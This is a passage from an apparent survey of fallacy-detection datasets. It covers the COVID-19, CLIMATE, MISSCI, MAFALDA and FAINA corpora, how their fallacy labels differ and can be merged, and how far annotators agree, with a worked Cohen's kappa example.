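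| Faulty reasoning | False analogy, hasty generalization, post hoc (mistaking a coincidence or correlation for a cause), false cause (naming the wrong cause) |
| Language | Vagueness |

Two undergraduates labelled the claims after 90 minutes of training. They worked through 20 yes-or-no questions in a fixed order, starting with whether the claim was an unassailable fact and whether it offered any evidence, and stopped at the first fault. Questions about faulty reasoning came late in the list, and vagueness came last. A claim with several faults should therefore be labelled with the one that comes earliest in the list, although the students were also told to prefer the fault that the fact-checker had flagged most clearly.

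The printed list of questions has a flaw, because an annotator who follows it labels a claim that states no cause as "real" news before reaching the question about vagueness. Yet vagueness is one of the four most common labels, so the students probably did not follow the list exactly.

A specialist in rhetoric settled the students' disagreements and reclassified four of the 526 claims as fabrications. The remaining 522 each have one fallacy label, partly because of the specialist's decisions, since one of the students had found no fallacy in 67 of the original claims.

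The corpus has no proper set of non-fallacious texts. Alhindi and colleagues describe about half of it as "No Fallacy", but that half mixes reliable reports with complete fabrications, and nobody checked the fabrications for fallacies.

One claim that Musi and colleagues use to illustrate their questions shows why the text alone may not be enough to identify a fallacy. The claim is that physical distancing and face masks are unnecessary because the World Health Organization (WHO) has stated that asymptomatic spread of COVID-19 is "very rare". Fact-checkers found the fault in the word "asymptomatic", which scientists use only for infected people who never develop symptoms, while the public also applies it to people who don't have symptoms yet. The WHO official was not talking about that second group, so the statement gives no reassurance about them. A sceptical reader might point out that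 people with symptoms can still infect others, but finding the fault in "asymptomatic" requires knowing the word's technical meaning and what the official had in mind.

Cherry picking usually can't be seen in the text itself, because the fault lies in the evidence the writer left out. For example, the claim that health authorities discourage people from wearing face masks was accurate early in the pandemic, when medical workers were short of masks, but authorities reversed that advice as new evidence came in. Someone who read the claim without knowing its date or the later advice would find nothing wrong with it.

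The text may also leave out part of the original post. Many posts relied on images or videos, such as photographs of unrelated demonstrations presented as protests about COVID-19. Some texts appear to be a fact-checker's summary. One begins, "Says Joe Biden has said 150 million Americans died from guns", which reports someone's accusation rather than quoting it.

### News about climate change

Alhindi and colleagues applied the same ten types to news about climate change. Their CLIMATE corpus draws on 92 articles that scientists had reviewed for the website Climate Feedback. The scientists had picked out passages, mostly one to three sentences long, and commented on each. Two annotators labelled 778 of these passages with the help of the comments, and an expert decided every final label, even where the two had agreed. The expert found a fallacy in 477 passages and none in the other 301. Those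 301 are more useful negative examples than the ones in the COVID-19 corpus, because they come from the same articles as the fallacious passages and went through the same check.

For their experiments, Alhindi and colleagues merged post hoc with false cause, which left nine types. Cherry picking is the most common, with 105 segments, followed by vagueness with 74 and red herring with 69. There are only eight hasty generalizations. A red herring in this corpus is typically an irrelevant or misleading question. A hypothetical article about sea levels might ask how often climate scientists fly to conferences.

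Jin and colleagues had published their own climate dataset, LogicClimate, but Alhindi and colleagues did not use it because its passages can run to several paragraphs with no indication of where the fallacy is.

In both of these corpora, the annotators read the fact-checkers' comments when they assigned labels, but a classifier usually doesn't have those comments. Alhindi and colleagues gave their model the scientists' comments for some of the CLIMATE training examples but not for the test, and used no comments for the COVID-19 corpus. A wrong answer from their model may therefore be due to missing information rather than poor reasoning.

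### Claims that misuse scientific papers

Glockner, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *MISSCI*, put the missing information into the dataset itself. They started with 527 articles from the fact-checking site Health Feedback and looked for false claims that cite a real scientific publication as proof. Annotators went through 8,695 links and found 208 that led to a publication misrepresented in this way. From these, they reconstructed 184 arguments, most of them about COVID-19. Each argument has several parts, as this simplified example shows:

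| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| False claim | COVID-19 vaccines inhibit the repair of DNA damage |
| Accurate premise, taken from the study | The spike protein of the virus inhibits the repair of DNA damage |
| Context from the study | The researchers observed this with the virus's own spike protein |
| Fallacious premise, left unstated | The spike protein from the vaccine behaves like that of the virus |
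| Type of fallacy | False equivalence |

The dataset states explicitly how the faulty reasoning works. Let P be the accurate premise, F the fallacious premises and c the false claim. Then P alone does not support c, but P and F together do:

- P ⇏ c
- P ∪ F ⇒ c

The arrow stands for strong inductive support, not strict proof, which empirical studies can't provide.

Each missing step from the study to the claim is a reasoning gap. The 184 arguments have one to five gaps each, 435 in total, sorted into nine types of fallacy. A gap can have several acceptable labels. In the example, the arguer may assume that the two spike proteins behave alike, which is false equivalence, or may not distinguish between them, which is ambiguity. In a 2022 annotation study of COVID-19 misinformation, Claire Bonial and colleagues had already found that annotators can often reword one fallacy to fit the definition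 of another.

The most common type is the fallacy of exclusion, which means ignoring part of the study that undermines the claim. This label could apply to almost every gap, because every gap depends on something in the study that counts against the claim, so the annotators were told to prefer a more specific one.

The labels describe the reasoning needed to derive the claim from the study. The person who made the claim may not have reasoned this way, since they may only have skimmed the paper.

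An experiment by Glockner and colleagues suggests that the hard part of classifying a fallacy is working out its unstated premise. When GPT-4 received the claim, the accurate premise and the relevant context, but had to infer the fallacious premise, its first choice of fallacy type was acceptable for 32% of the reasoning gaps. When it also received the fallacious premise, it named the right type 74% of the time. The two scores are not strictly comparable, because every premise in the second test had exactly one correct label, but the difference is large.

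*Missci* contains no accurate claims, so it cannot be used to test whether a system would wrongly flag a claim that cites a study correctly. Its context passages are also paraphrases from the fact-checking articles, so a fact-checker has already picked out the relevant part of the study. *Grounding Fallacies Misrepresenting Scientific Publications in Evidence* (2025), by some of the same researchers, links the fallacies to passages in the studies themselves, which is closer to what a reader checking a citation has to do.

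### Comparing the datasets

Ramponi and colleagues compare FAINA with 13 earlier fallacy datasets, and other researchers often take sizes from summaries of this kind. Their figures for LOGIC, CLIMATE, the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues and the 2022 debate corpus match the original papers. Several others need a comment:

- **ElecDeb60to20:** They list 1,989 fallacies. This equals the number of tags that mark the beginning of a fallacy in the 2023 data, but adding the 232 new fallacies to the original 1,628 gives only 1,860. Goffredo, Dore and colleagues (2025), in *DISPUTool 3.0*, a paper on a tool for analysing debates, report 2,744 fallacies in 44 debates. Part of the increase may come from debates labelled later, since the 2022 count covered 31.
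- **COVID-19:** They list 526, the number of claims that the students labelled. The final number with a fallacy is 522. Alhindi and colleagues give 621, which neither figure explains.
- **German Argotario and Change My View:** As the earlier table of sizes shows, their figures differ from those in the original papers.

Ramponi and colleagues describe the 2022 debate corpus as labelled by snippet and the 2023 version as labelled by span, though in both the annotators marked where each fallacy begins and ends. They leave out the propaganda news corpus, which they treat as work on a related task.

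The table below uses the original papers' figures where possible. The English Argotario figure is a later count because the original paper gives only an approximate total.

| Dataset | Genre | Size | Types | Unit labelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Argotario, English | Game answers | 909 fallacious, 429 non-fallacious | 5 | Answer with its question |
| Argotario, German | Game answers | 307 fallacious, 123 non-fallacious | 5 | Answer with its question |
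| LOGIC | Quiz items | 2,449 fallacious | 13 | Whole text |
| Change My View | Reddit comments | 7,242, half of them ad hominem | 1 | Whole comment |
| Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues | Reddit comments | 1,708 fallacious, 1,650 without the alleged fallacy | 8 | Span within a comment |
| CoCoLoFa | Comments on news, written on request | 4,576 fallacious, 3,130 non-fallacious | 8 | Whole comment |
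| SmartyPat-Bench | Reddit posts | 502 fallacious | 14 | Whole post |
| ElecDeb60To16 | Presidential debates | 1,628 fallacies in 31 debates | 6 (14 with subtypes) | Span |
| ElecDeb60to20 | Presidential debates | 1,860 to 2,744 fallacies, depending on the count | 6 | Span |
| Propaganda corpus of Da San Martino and colleagues | News articles | 7,485 fragments in 451 articles | 18 | Span, overlaps allowed |
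| COVID-19 corpus of Musi and colleagues | Fact-checked posts and news | 522 fallacious out of 1,135 claims | 10 | Claim |
| CLIMATE | News articles | 477 fallacious, 301 non-fallacious | 10 | Segment, mostly one to three sentences |
| *Missci* | False claims that cite a study | 435 reasoning gaps in 184 arguments | 9 | Reasoning gap |
| FAINA | Italian tweets | 11,064 spans by two annotators in 1,440 tweets | 20 | Span, overlaps allowed |
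| MAFALDA | Mixed, from earlier datasets | 260 fallacies in 200 texts | 23 | Span of whole sentences |

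## How do the label sets differ, and can they be merged?

The datasets label anywhere from one type of fallacy to 23, and their makers had no standard list to start from. Aristotle listed 13 fallacies, while Bo Bennett's reference book *Logically Fallacious* has more than 300. Lists of propaganda techniques vary too. Before choosing their 18, Da San Martino and colleagues compared lists of seven, 24 and 69, which differ mainly because some authors ignore certain techniques or define one so broadly that it includes others. Training a classifier on several datasets, or testing it on a new one, requires working out which labels mean the same thing.

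### Few types in common

In the most extreme case, two Reddit datasets share no fallacy types. The Change My View corpus labels only ad hominem, which is not among the eight types in Sahai and colleagues' dataset. A classifier trained on one therefore cannot assign the correct type to any fallacy labelled in the other.

Larger label sets overlap less than their size suggests. Alhindi and colleagues merged the labels of Argotario, the propaganda corpus, LOGIC, the COVID-19 corpus and CLIMATE into 28 types. By their count, 16 of these occur in only one dataset, ten in the propaganda corpus and six in LOGIC. Another four occur only in the COVID-19 and CLIMATE corpora, which use the same list of labels. Only two types, irrelevant authority and red herring, occur in all five datasets.

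### One name, several meanings

Even a type that occurs everywhere may not mean the same thing everywhere. Alhindi and colleagues print the original definitions side by side, and those for appeals to authority conflict:

| Dataset | Original label | What counts |
|---|---|---|
| Argotario | Irrelevant authority | Citing an authority who has nothing to do with the subject; citing authorities is otherwise acceptable |
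| Propaganda news | Appeal to authority | Calling a claim true simply because a valid expert supports it, with no other evidence; also citing someone who is not an expert |
| LOGIC | Fallacy of credibility | An appeal to "some form of ethics, authority, or credibility" |
| COVID-19 and CLIMATE | False authority | Citing someone who lacks credibility or knowledge, or altering what an authority said |

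The datasets define the authority fallacy differently. "The chief medical officer says the vaccine is safe, so it is safe" is not a fallacy under Argotario's definition, because the officer is a relevant authority, but it is one under the propaganda definition. LOGIC's definition is broad enough to include it, but the examples Jin and colleagues print involve experts in the wrong field, such as an astronomy professor who vouches for ghosts. Alhindi and colleagues attribute their model's uneven results on this label to the inconsistent definitions.

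Red herring has much the same definition in every dataset but takes different forms. It tends to be a short phrase in the propaganda news, a misleading question in CLIMATE, and a mention of something irrelevant in LOGIC.

One type can also go by several names. LOGIC uses *fallacy of extension* for attacking a caricature of the opponent's view, which most people call a straw man. *Boosting Logical Fallacy Reasoning in LLMs via Logical Structure Tree* (2024) gives other names for several more LOGIC types, including "fallacy of logic" for the deductive fallacy.

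### Broad labels and narrow ones

LOGIC's "intentional fallacy" is the broadest label in any of these sets. In literary criticism, the term refers to the mistake of judging a work by what its author intended. In LOGIC it means an intentional or subconscious choice to support an argument incorrectly, which could describe almost any fallacy. *Reason from Fallacy* (2024), which uses the same 13 types, calls it "a custom category". According to *Beyond Logical Forms*, it contains several distinct fallacies besides the literary one:

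- shifting the burden of proof, as in concluding that extraterrestrials don't exist because nobody has proved that they do
- moving the goalposts, which means demanding more evidence once the original demand has been met
- no true Scotsman, which means protecting a generalization by declaring that any counterexample is not a genuine member of the group.

These arguments share no logical form. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* (2022), a paper on LOGIC, adds to the confusion with its example of a woman who picks a doctor on one friend's advice, which looks more like a hasty generalization.

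The breadth of the label caused problems in *Beyond Logical Forms*, which used a language model to extract typical patterns from LOGIC's examples. The model sometimes missed fallacies that shared a label, probably because the label's name led it to look for the usual meaning. The researchers had to pick out the examples of shifting the burden of proof by hand and run the extraction again. In LogicClimate, the climate dataset that Jin and colleagues labelled with the same 13 types, intentional fallacy is the most common, at 26% of the examples.

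Some labels are broader in one dataset than in another. LOGIC's hasty generalizations include slippery slopes, which Sahai and colleagues treat as a separate type, and its false causes include post hoc arguments, which Musi and colleagues separate. A program can convert narrow labels into broad ones, for example by replacing every "post hoc" with "false cause", but splitting a broad label into narrow ones requires someone to reread the texts.

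### Techniques that may not be fallacies

The labels for loaded language, slogans and repetition come from research on propaganda. Helwe and colleagues exclude slogans and repetition because they contain no argument, and they exclude bare emotion for the same reason. In their scheme, "Think of the poor children!" is not a fallacy, but adding "and vote for me" makes it one. *SemEval-2020 Task 11* (2020), which describes a competition on detecting propaganda techniques, makes a similar distinction. It presents loaded language and appeals to fear as ways of working on the audience's emotions, and uses the term "logical fallacies" for techniques such as straw man and red herring.

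One could count loaded language as a fallacy because wording can serve as a premise. Someone who writes "this insane climate tax" gives readers a reason to oppose the tax without defending that reason. This may well be a fallacy on the pragma-dialectical view, which counts any breach of the rules of reasonable discussion. Ramponi and colleagues tried to keep the label tied to arguments by telling annotators to ignore emotive words that play no part in the argumentation. They also discarded tweets of fewer than five tokens as unlikely to contain an argument.

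A practical objection to labels about wording is that they displace other labels. Loaded language is the largest of the 28 types in the merged data of Alhindi and colleagues, with 2,080 of 11,662 examples. The expert who reviewed their model's errors found that it tended to choose a label about wording even when another fallacy mattered more. One passage calls a woman a lunatic and adds that her lawyer is "even loonier". The model labelled it name-calling, while the expert and the original annotators chose doubt, because the aim is to undermine the lawyer's credibility. Alhindi and colleagues suggest considering labels about wording only after ruling out the rest.

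Including labels for emotive words and labels for flawed arguments in one dataset does little harm if researchers report scores for each kind separately. A single score over both mixes the ability to recognise emotive words with the ability to judge arguments.

### Merging by renaming

Alhindi and colleagues started with four lists containing 46 labels: five from Argotario, 18 from the propaganda corpus, 13 from LOGIC, and the ten that the COVID-19 and CLIMATE corpora share. They reached 28 types as follows:

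1. They dropped three propaganda techniques: repetition, which is not an argument, and the rare bandwagon and intentional vagueness.
2. They fused labels that overlapped fully or partly, and kept the most frequent or most representative name. False cause, post hoc and false causality became causal oversimplification. Fallacy of relevance became red herring, and all the authority labels in the table above became irrelevant authority.
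3. They removed phrases such as "appeal to" from the names, because their model had been choosing labels that contained them too often. Appeal to emotion became "emotional language".
4. They left out all non-fallacious texts, which would have outnumbered the 28 types combined.

Some duplicates remain after merging. Straw man and LOGIC's fallacy of extension are still separate types. So are equivocation and vagueness, although vagueness includes words that shift in meaning during an argument. Whataboutism, answering an argument with a charge of hypocrisy, is a separate type for the propaganda news but is classed as ad hominem in LOGIC. The rare bandwagon examples could have been merged into ad populum.

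These duplicates don't confuse the model much, because for each text it can choose only from the types in that text's own dataset. But the merger doesn't produce a single label set, so the model has to label a distortion of an opponent's view "fallacy of extension" in a quiz item and "straw man" in a news article.

### Merging by relabelling

For MAFALDA, Helwe and colleagues merged texts as well as labels. They collected 9,745 texts from four sources: 8,576 from the Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues, 583 quiz items and climate passages from Jin and colleagues, 336 articles from the propaganda corpus, and 250 passages from presidential debates. They discarded all the old labels and labelled 200 texts from scratch.

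Of the 200 texts, 124 come from Reddit, 59 from Jin and colleagues and 17 from the debates. None come from the propaganda corpus, because its articles were over 5,000 characters long and including even one would have skewed the work. Reddit supplies 88% of the whole collection but only 62% of the sample, although Helwe and colleagues describe the sample as mirroring the collection's mix of sources.

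They built the label set by hand from the types in earlier datasets, using each dataset's definitions to find equivalents. They made these changes:

- **Too broad:** Appeal to emotion gave way to separate labels for anger, fear, pity and positive emotion. They dropped intentional fallacy.
- **Too similar:** Begging the question joined circular reasoning.
- **Found in only one work:** They dropped the confusion technique, which occurs only in the propaganda corpus.
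- **Not an argument:** They dropped repetition, slogans and flag-waving.
- **Too vague in use:** Once they started labelling, red herring proved too vague, and they replaced it with narrower types such as appeal to worse problems.
- **Missing:** They kept finding arguments that resembled hasty generalizations but ran the other way, from a whole to its parts, and added the fallacy of division.

The result has three levels. Level 0 is a binary label for whether a text is fallacious. Level 1 has three categories that go back to Aristotle, and Level 2 has the 23 types.

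| Level 1 | Level 2 |
|---|---|
| Pathos (emotion) | Appeals to anger, fear, pity, positive emotion, ridicule and worse problems |
| Ethos (credibility) | Abusive ad hominem, tu quoque, guilt by association, ad populum, appeals to authority, nature and tradition |
| Logos (logic) | Causal oversimplification, false causality, circular reasoning, equivocation, fallacy of division, false analogy, false dilemma, hasty generalization, slippery slope, straw man |

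Helwe and colleagues accept that some fallacy types in MAFALDA could go in more than one category. For example, it is not obvious why dismissing litter as trivial next to global warming is classed as an appeal to emotion. MAFALDA groups appeal to authority with ad hominem as fallacies of credibility. *Robust and Explainable Identification of Logical Fallacies in Natural Language Arguments* instead groups it with false causality under "defective induction" and classes ad hominem as a fallacy of relevance. A system's score on broad categories therefore depends on which grouping is used.

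### Merging for a new dataset

Ramponi and colleagues did not reuse any old texts. They needed labels for the Italian tweets in FAINA, so they compiled 41 fallacies from earlier work, tried them out on 15% of the tweets, and unified those with similar definitions until 20 remained. Their guidelines list what several of the 20 absorbed:

| FAINA label | Includes |
|---|---|
| Causal oversimplification | False cause, post hoc |
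| Appeal to authority | Ad populum and bandwagon; appeals to the writer's own authority |
| Appeal to emotion | Appeal to fear or prejudice |
| Red herring | Appeals to worse problems, tradition and nature |
| Vagueness | Equivocation |
| False analogy | False equivalence |
| Ad hominem | Personal abuse, accusations of self-interest, tu quoque |
| Name-calling | Reductio ad Hitlerum (discrediting an idea by linking it to a hated group) |

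Most of FAINA's definitions come from the COVID-19 and propaganda datasets, a choice Ramponi and colleagues link to the persuasive nature of the tweets. The choice of sources also explains why FAINA has labels for loaded language, slogans and flag-waving, which MAFALDA lacks. Repetition has no label of its own, but the guidelines list it as one sign of loaded language.

The two teams made opposite decisions on several points, including red herring. Helwe and colleagues found the label too vague for MAFALDA and used narrower types instead. For FAINA, Ramponi and colleagues put three of those types, the appeals to worse problems, tradition and nature, back into red herring. A program can relabel these three MAFALDA types as red herring, but someone would have to reread every red herring in FAINA to give it a MAFALDA label.

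### Where false cause ends up

In one of LOGIC's examples, a speaker notices that it rains whenever they wash their car and concludes that washing the car affects the weather. Jin and colleagues label this false causality, in which a speaker typically infers that one thing causes another because the two occur together.

In the merger by Alhindi and colleagues, the car-washing argument becomes a causal oversimplification, the propaganda corpus's term for naming one cause of something that has several. Car washing doesn't cause rain at all, so the label doesn't fit. Of the 677 examples in the merged class, only the 173 from the propaganda news originally had that label. The other 504, about three quarters, had been labelled as some kind of false cause.

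In MAFALDA, the argument remains a false causality. Helwe and colleagues use causal oversimplification only when the cause is real but incomplete, such as when someone blames a president alone for an economic crisis. They found the distinction hard to apply to some texts, including the prediction about the New Hampshire primary, for which they accept either label.

Under FAINA's labels, the argument is again a causal oversimplification. Ramponi and colleagues illustrate this label with a tweet by someone who has just had the car washed and is sure that months of drought will soon end.

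*Truth or Sophistry?* merges earlier lists into ten types and keeps false cause as one of them. It puts false cause in the category "Distraction/Distortion" with straw man and red herring, and hasty generalization in "Flaws in Reasoning/Evidence".

The table shows where some other labels end up.

| Original label | Alhindi and colleagues | MAFALDA | FAINA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False cause, post hoc | Causal oversimplification | False causality | Causal oversimplification |
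| Slippery slope | Hasty generalization, in LOGIC's examples | Slippery slope | Slippery slope |
| Ad populum | Ad populum | Ad populum | Appeal to authority |
| Tu quoque | Ad hominem or whataboutism | Tu quoque | Ad hominem |
| Equivocation | Equivocation | Equivocation | Vagueness |
| Red herring | Red herring | Narrower types | Red herring |
| Loaded language, slogans | Kept | No label | Kept |

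### How many old labels survive

Helwe and colleagues also relabelled 200 texts to test how far old labels can be trusted under a new scheme. Of these, 143 (71.5%) kept a label similar to the original, meaning that at least one of the original fallacies was among the new labels or that the text was labelled non-fallacious both times.

MAFALDA gives several reasons for the mismatches between its labels and those of its sources. It has types that the sources lacked, such as appeal to ridicule, and lacks others that they had, such as intentional fallacy. Some labels changed only in detail, for example from appeal to emotion to appeal to fear. MAFALDA also allows several alternative labels for a passage, so its version has more labels per text. Its annotators found fallacies in some of the 71 texts that the sources had labelled non-fallacious, because the workers on the Reddit corpus had checked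 each comment for only one type.

The test was lenient because it allowed alternative labels, which makes a match more likely, and also counted agreement on non-fallacious texts. Up to 63 of the 143 matches could be of this second kind. If all 63 were, only 80 of the 137 texts that Helwe and colleagues found fallacious (58%) kept a similar label. About 40% of the new fallacy labels are of types absent from the sample's original labels, such as causal oversimplification (23 labels) and appeal to ridicule (20).

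If Helwe and colleagues had only renamed the old labels, at least 57 of the 200 texts would have had a wrong or outdated label. Part of the difference between the old and new labels reflects the subjectivity of the task, since two teams using the same definitions would also disagree on some texts.

### What merging cannot repair

The people who collected the texts chose them using the old definitions. Argotario players were asked to write appeals to irrelevant authorities, so an answer that cited a relevant expert would count as non-fallacious. A similar sentence by a journalist is labeled as an appeal to authority in the propaganda corpus. Putting both datasets under one label doesn't remove this contradiction, and it is harder to see because Alhindi and colleagues left out non-fallacious texts.

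A missing label in merged data is also ambiguous, because it can mean either that annotators found no fallacy of that type or that they never looked for one. Jin and colleagues had no label for loaded language, so LOGIC examples that contain it aren't marked for it. In the propaganda corpus, annotators looked for loaded language in every article.

Some fallacy types also appear in only one genre. In the 28-type merger, every example of circular reasoning comes from LOGIC and every slogan from the news. A researcher therefore can't use these data to test whether a classifier would recognise circular reasoning in a newspaper, even with consistent label names.

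Relabelling solves some of these problems, but it is slow. Labelling the 200 texts in MAFALDA took 130 person-hours. At that rate, the remaining 9,545 would take about 6,200 hours, or more than three years of full-time work for one person. The collection would still contain only the texts the original researchers chose.

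## How far do people agree on which fallacy a text contains?

When Helwe and colleagues relabelled 200 texts, more than a quarter got a different label. Some of these changes came from their new label set, so the result doesn't show how often people disagree when they follow the same instructions. Other dataset makers have measured such disagreement directly, usually by giving the same texts to two or more annotators.

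### Measuring agreement

Counting identical answers is misleading, because people who guess will sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. Suppose Anna and Ben each read the same 100 comments and decide whether each one contains a fallacy:

| | Ben: fallacy | Ben: no fallacy |
|---|---|---|
| Anna: fallacy | 40 | 15 |
| Anna: no fallacy | 10 | 35 |

They agree on 75 comments. Anna answers "fallacy" 55% of the time and Ben 50%. If they gave these answers at random, they would both say "fallacy" in 0.55 × 0.50 = 27.5% of cases and both say "no fallacy" in 0.45 × 0.50 = 22.5%, so luck alone would produce 50% agreement. Kappa measures how much of the distance from there to perfect agreement they cover:

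κ = (0.75 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.50

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. A high kappa is harder to reach when fallacies are rare. If two annotators each mark ten of 100 comments as fallacious and only five are the same, they agree on 90 comments. Chance alone would produce agreement on about 82, so kappa is only 0.44.

Krippendorff's alpha uses the same scale and can handle more than two annotators and missing answers. *You Can't Quarantine the Truth* (Bonial, Hudson and colleagues, 2022), a study of COVID-19 documents, cites a rule of thumb that values below 0.67 are inconclusive.

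Spans need a different measure, because two annotators may mark overlapping stretches of different lengths, or one may mark a stretch that the other doesn't. Gamma pairs the two annotators' spans to make them as similar as possible. It adds a penalty for each pair that doesn't line up and each span without a partner, then compares the total with what randomly placed spans would produce. A gamma of 1 again means perfect agreement. A related measure, gamma-cat, focuses on whether the paired spans have the same type.

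### What the datasets report

Helwe and colleagues and Glockner and colleagues collected several of these figures from earlier papers.

| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Measure | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change My View | Whether a comment is an ad hominem | Kappa | 0.79 |
| Reddit corpus of Sahai and colleagues | Whether a comment contains the alleged fallacy | Kappa | 0.515 on average (0.38 to 0.64 by type) |
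| The same corpus | Which words contain it | Gamma | 0.60 to 0.80 by type |
| CLIMATE | Type of fallacy in a passage | Kappa | 0.47 |
| COVID-19 corpus of Musi and colleagues | Type of fallacy in a claim | Kappa | 0.52 |
| *Missci* | Type of fallacy in a reasoning gap | Alpha | 0.52 |
| COVID-19 documents of Bonial and colleagues | Whether a sentence contains a fallacy; which type | Alpha | 0.47; 0.51 |
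| Presidential debates | Fallacies in a sample of the debates | Alpha | 0.46 to 0.60 |
| Propaganda news | Spans of propaganda techniques | Gamma | 0.26, then 0.60 after reconciliation |
| FAINA | Spans; their types | Gamma; gamma-cat | 0.62; 0.54 |

Ranking the datasets by these numbers would be wrong because kappa, alpha and gamma calculate chance agreement differently, and the annotators' tasks differed even more. The Reddit workers knew which fallacy to look for and only answered yes or no, while the CLIMATE annotators chose from a list of types with the help of scientists' comments. FAINA's figures were measured after its annotators had discussed their differences, so it is fairer to compare them with the propaganda corpus's 0.60 than with its 0.26.

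Some agreement figures also leave out cases where one annotator missed a fallacy entirely. The alpha for *Missci* covers only the 253 pieces of faulty reasoning that at least two annotators found. Glockner and colleagues also compared each annotator's work with the combined version for 70 arguments that three annotators had completed. On average, one annotator found 72.5% of the faulty reasoning.

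Agreement scores are safer to compare within a single dataset, where the people and procedure are the same. The Reddit workers agreed most on appeals to authority (0.64) and least on hasty generalizations (0.38) and false dilemmas (0.40). An appeal to authority usually names the authority, which annotators can point to, whereas to recognise a hasty generalization they must decide how much evidence would have been enough.

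### Two trained readers and 26 documents

Bonial and colleagues looked for fallacies in 26 documents about COVID-19, including news reports, social media posts and scientific abstracts. Nobody had written or selected these documents as examples of a particular fallacy. Two of the researchers, both trained in linguistics, labelled each of the 827 sentences with one of Argotario's five fallacies or "none".

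Discussion between the two annotators did not clearly improve their agreement. After labelling most of the documents, they met to go through their differences, agreed on a final version of nine documents, and then labelled two more. Alpha for whether a sentence contained a fallacy rose slightly, from 0.46 to 0.51, but alpha for the type of fallacy fell from 0.54 to 0.31. The fall may mean little, since the two new documents had only 44 annotations and alpha for the type covers only the sentences that both annotators thought fallacious.

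Across the whole corpus, both annotators saw a fallacy in 120 sentences and gave 80 of them the same type. In 31 of the other 40, one annotator chose appeal to emotion and the other chose a different type, most often hasty generalization or red herring. One example is a prediction that governments will use the "Corona scare" to bring in vaccine mandates everywhere. The wording is alarming and the conclusion goes beyond the evidence, so appeal to emotion and hasty generalization both fit.

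The annotators could also agree on the type of fallacy but not on where it was. Both found red herrings in a short news item saying that Saudi Arabia was an ally of Israel and had joined a boycott of Qatar. They disagreed about the article's main point, so one marked the lines about the alliance and the other the lines about the boycott, which counts as no agreement when measured sentence by sentence.

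Bonial and colleagues suspect that this kind of mismatch caused much of the low agreement, since different annotators found roughly the same number of fallacies in any given document. They therefore propose showing readers a document's fallacy rate as a sign of its credibility. In the nine documents with agreed labels, the rate was 2% of sentences from health care sites (2 of 89) and 49% of sentences from general news (41 of 83). A peer-reviewed scientific abstract had no fallacies, while a disputed paper on the origin of the virus that had not been peer reviewed had a rate of 45%.

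The proposal is sensible if annotators' errors cancel out over a document, but the evidence for it is weak. The researchers picked the documents by hand from topics known for misinformation, and they did not check the rate against independent credibility ratings. A fallacy rate would also miss a document that states falsehoods without arguing for them.

### Settling disagreements or keeping them

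Most dataset makers settle disagreements before they publish, often by having an expert make the final decision, as Sahai and colleagues and Alhindi and colleagues did. This is reasonable because classifiers need definite labels for training and testing, and because some disagreements are mistakes, such as overlooking a word or forgetting a definition.

On this view, low agreement calls for better instructions. Bonial and colleagues planned to split hasty generalization into subtypes and to add a category for claims with no evidence at all. They also considered telling both annotators in advance what each author was arguing, so that they would judge red herrings against the same thesis.

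Helwe and colleagues argue that better instructions will not remove every disagreement, because a text can have several defensible readings. They give three kinds of case:

- **Unstated content:** On reading "Are you for America? Vote for me!", one person hears the implication that anyone else is against America, which makes it a false dilemma. Another hears no such implication.
- **Thresholds:** People differ on how harsh a remark must be to count as an ad hominem, or how alarming to count as an appeal to fear.
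- **Background knowledge:** "Use disinfectants or you will get Covid-19!" is a plausible warning to one reader. It is an appeal to fear to a reader who knows that the disease doesn't spread through contaminated surfaces.

The third case supports their position less well than the others. If the second reader is right about how the disease spreads, the first is missing a fact that could settle the disagreement, whereas no fact would settle what "Vote for me!" implies. In practice, it is hard to correct the mistakes without also erasing the differences in interpretation, which researchers call human label variation.

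### FAINA: two annotators, two sets of labels

Ramponi and colleagues designed FAINA to do this. Its 1,440 Italian tweets date from 2019 to 2022, with equal numbers on migration, climate change and public health. Two annotators, both native speakers with a background in linguistics and NLP, labelled every tweet in five rounds of 60, 120, 180, 360 and 720. In each round they:

1. worked separately, marking every span they thought fallacious and giving it one of the 20 types
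2. discussed every span on which they differed
3. corrected slips and lapses of attention, but left a difference in place if both readings were defensible
4. updated the guidelines and their earlier labels.

A final check of all the tweets followed. The work took about 380 person-hours, or some 16 minutes per tweet.

Discussion changed the agreement scores less and less over the rounds, partly because the annotators' first attempts were already closer to each other. But agreement after discussion did not keep rising, with gamma staying between 0.6 and 0.7 and gamma-cat between 0.5 and 0.6. Ramponi and colleagues take this as confirmation that people can resolve only part of the variation. They also noticed that the annotators became less willing to compromise in later rounds, perhaps because they understood the fallacy types better by then.

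Agreement on the finished dataset varies widely by fallacy type. It is highest for doubt and slogan (both 0.71), which have visible signs. The guidelines tell annotators that doubt often comes with question marks or words like "maybe", and that slogans are frequently hashtags. Agreement is lowest for cherry picking (0.34) and vagueness (0.37), followed by evading the burden of proof (0.43), loaded language (0.44) and red herring (0.44). To spot cherry picking, an annotator has to think of evidence that the tweet leaves out. Vagueness requires judging whether an imprecise word could mislead someone, and the two annotators clearly judged this differently, since one marked 536 cases and the other 802.

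The dataset's total of 11,064 spans combines 5,279 marked by one annotator and 5,785 marked by the other, so a fallacy that both marked counts twice. The average of 5,532 spans per annotator is fairer for comparison with datasets that publish a single final set of annotations.

Keeping both versions lets other researchers see where the annotators differed, and FadeIT, the competition based on FAINA, scores its entrants against both. But two versions are a small sample of the possible readings. The same two people also decided which of their disagreements were errors, and a third annotator might have decided some of those cases differently.

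### MAFALDA: several right answers in one key

Helwe and colleagues list the alternative labels for a span together in the answer key, and a system needs to give only one of them. The alternatives can include "no fallacy". When a passage contains two fallacies, the key lists the span twice and the system should find both.

The five MAFALDA researchers labelled the texts themselves, discussing each fallacious span until they settled on one label or agreed to accept several. Easy quiz items took less than a minute and contested ones up to half an hour. Because they worked together, MAFALDA has no independent agreement figure to compare with those of the other datasets.

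The paper gives conflicting counts of the spans. The introduction mentions 260 fallacies, while the dataset section mentions both 268 spans and 203. The breakdown in the appendix shows that 203 distinct spans have 268 labels between them, 14 of which are "no fallacy". That leaves 254 fallacy labels, so the figure of 260 remains unexplained.

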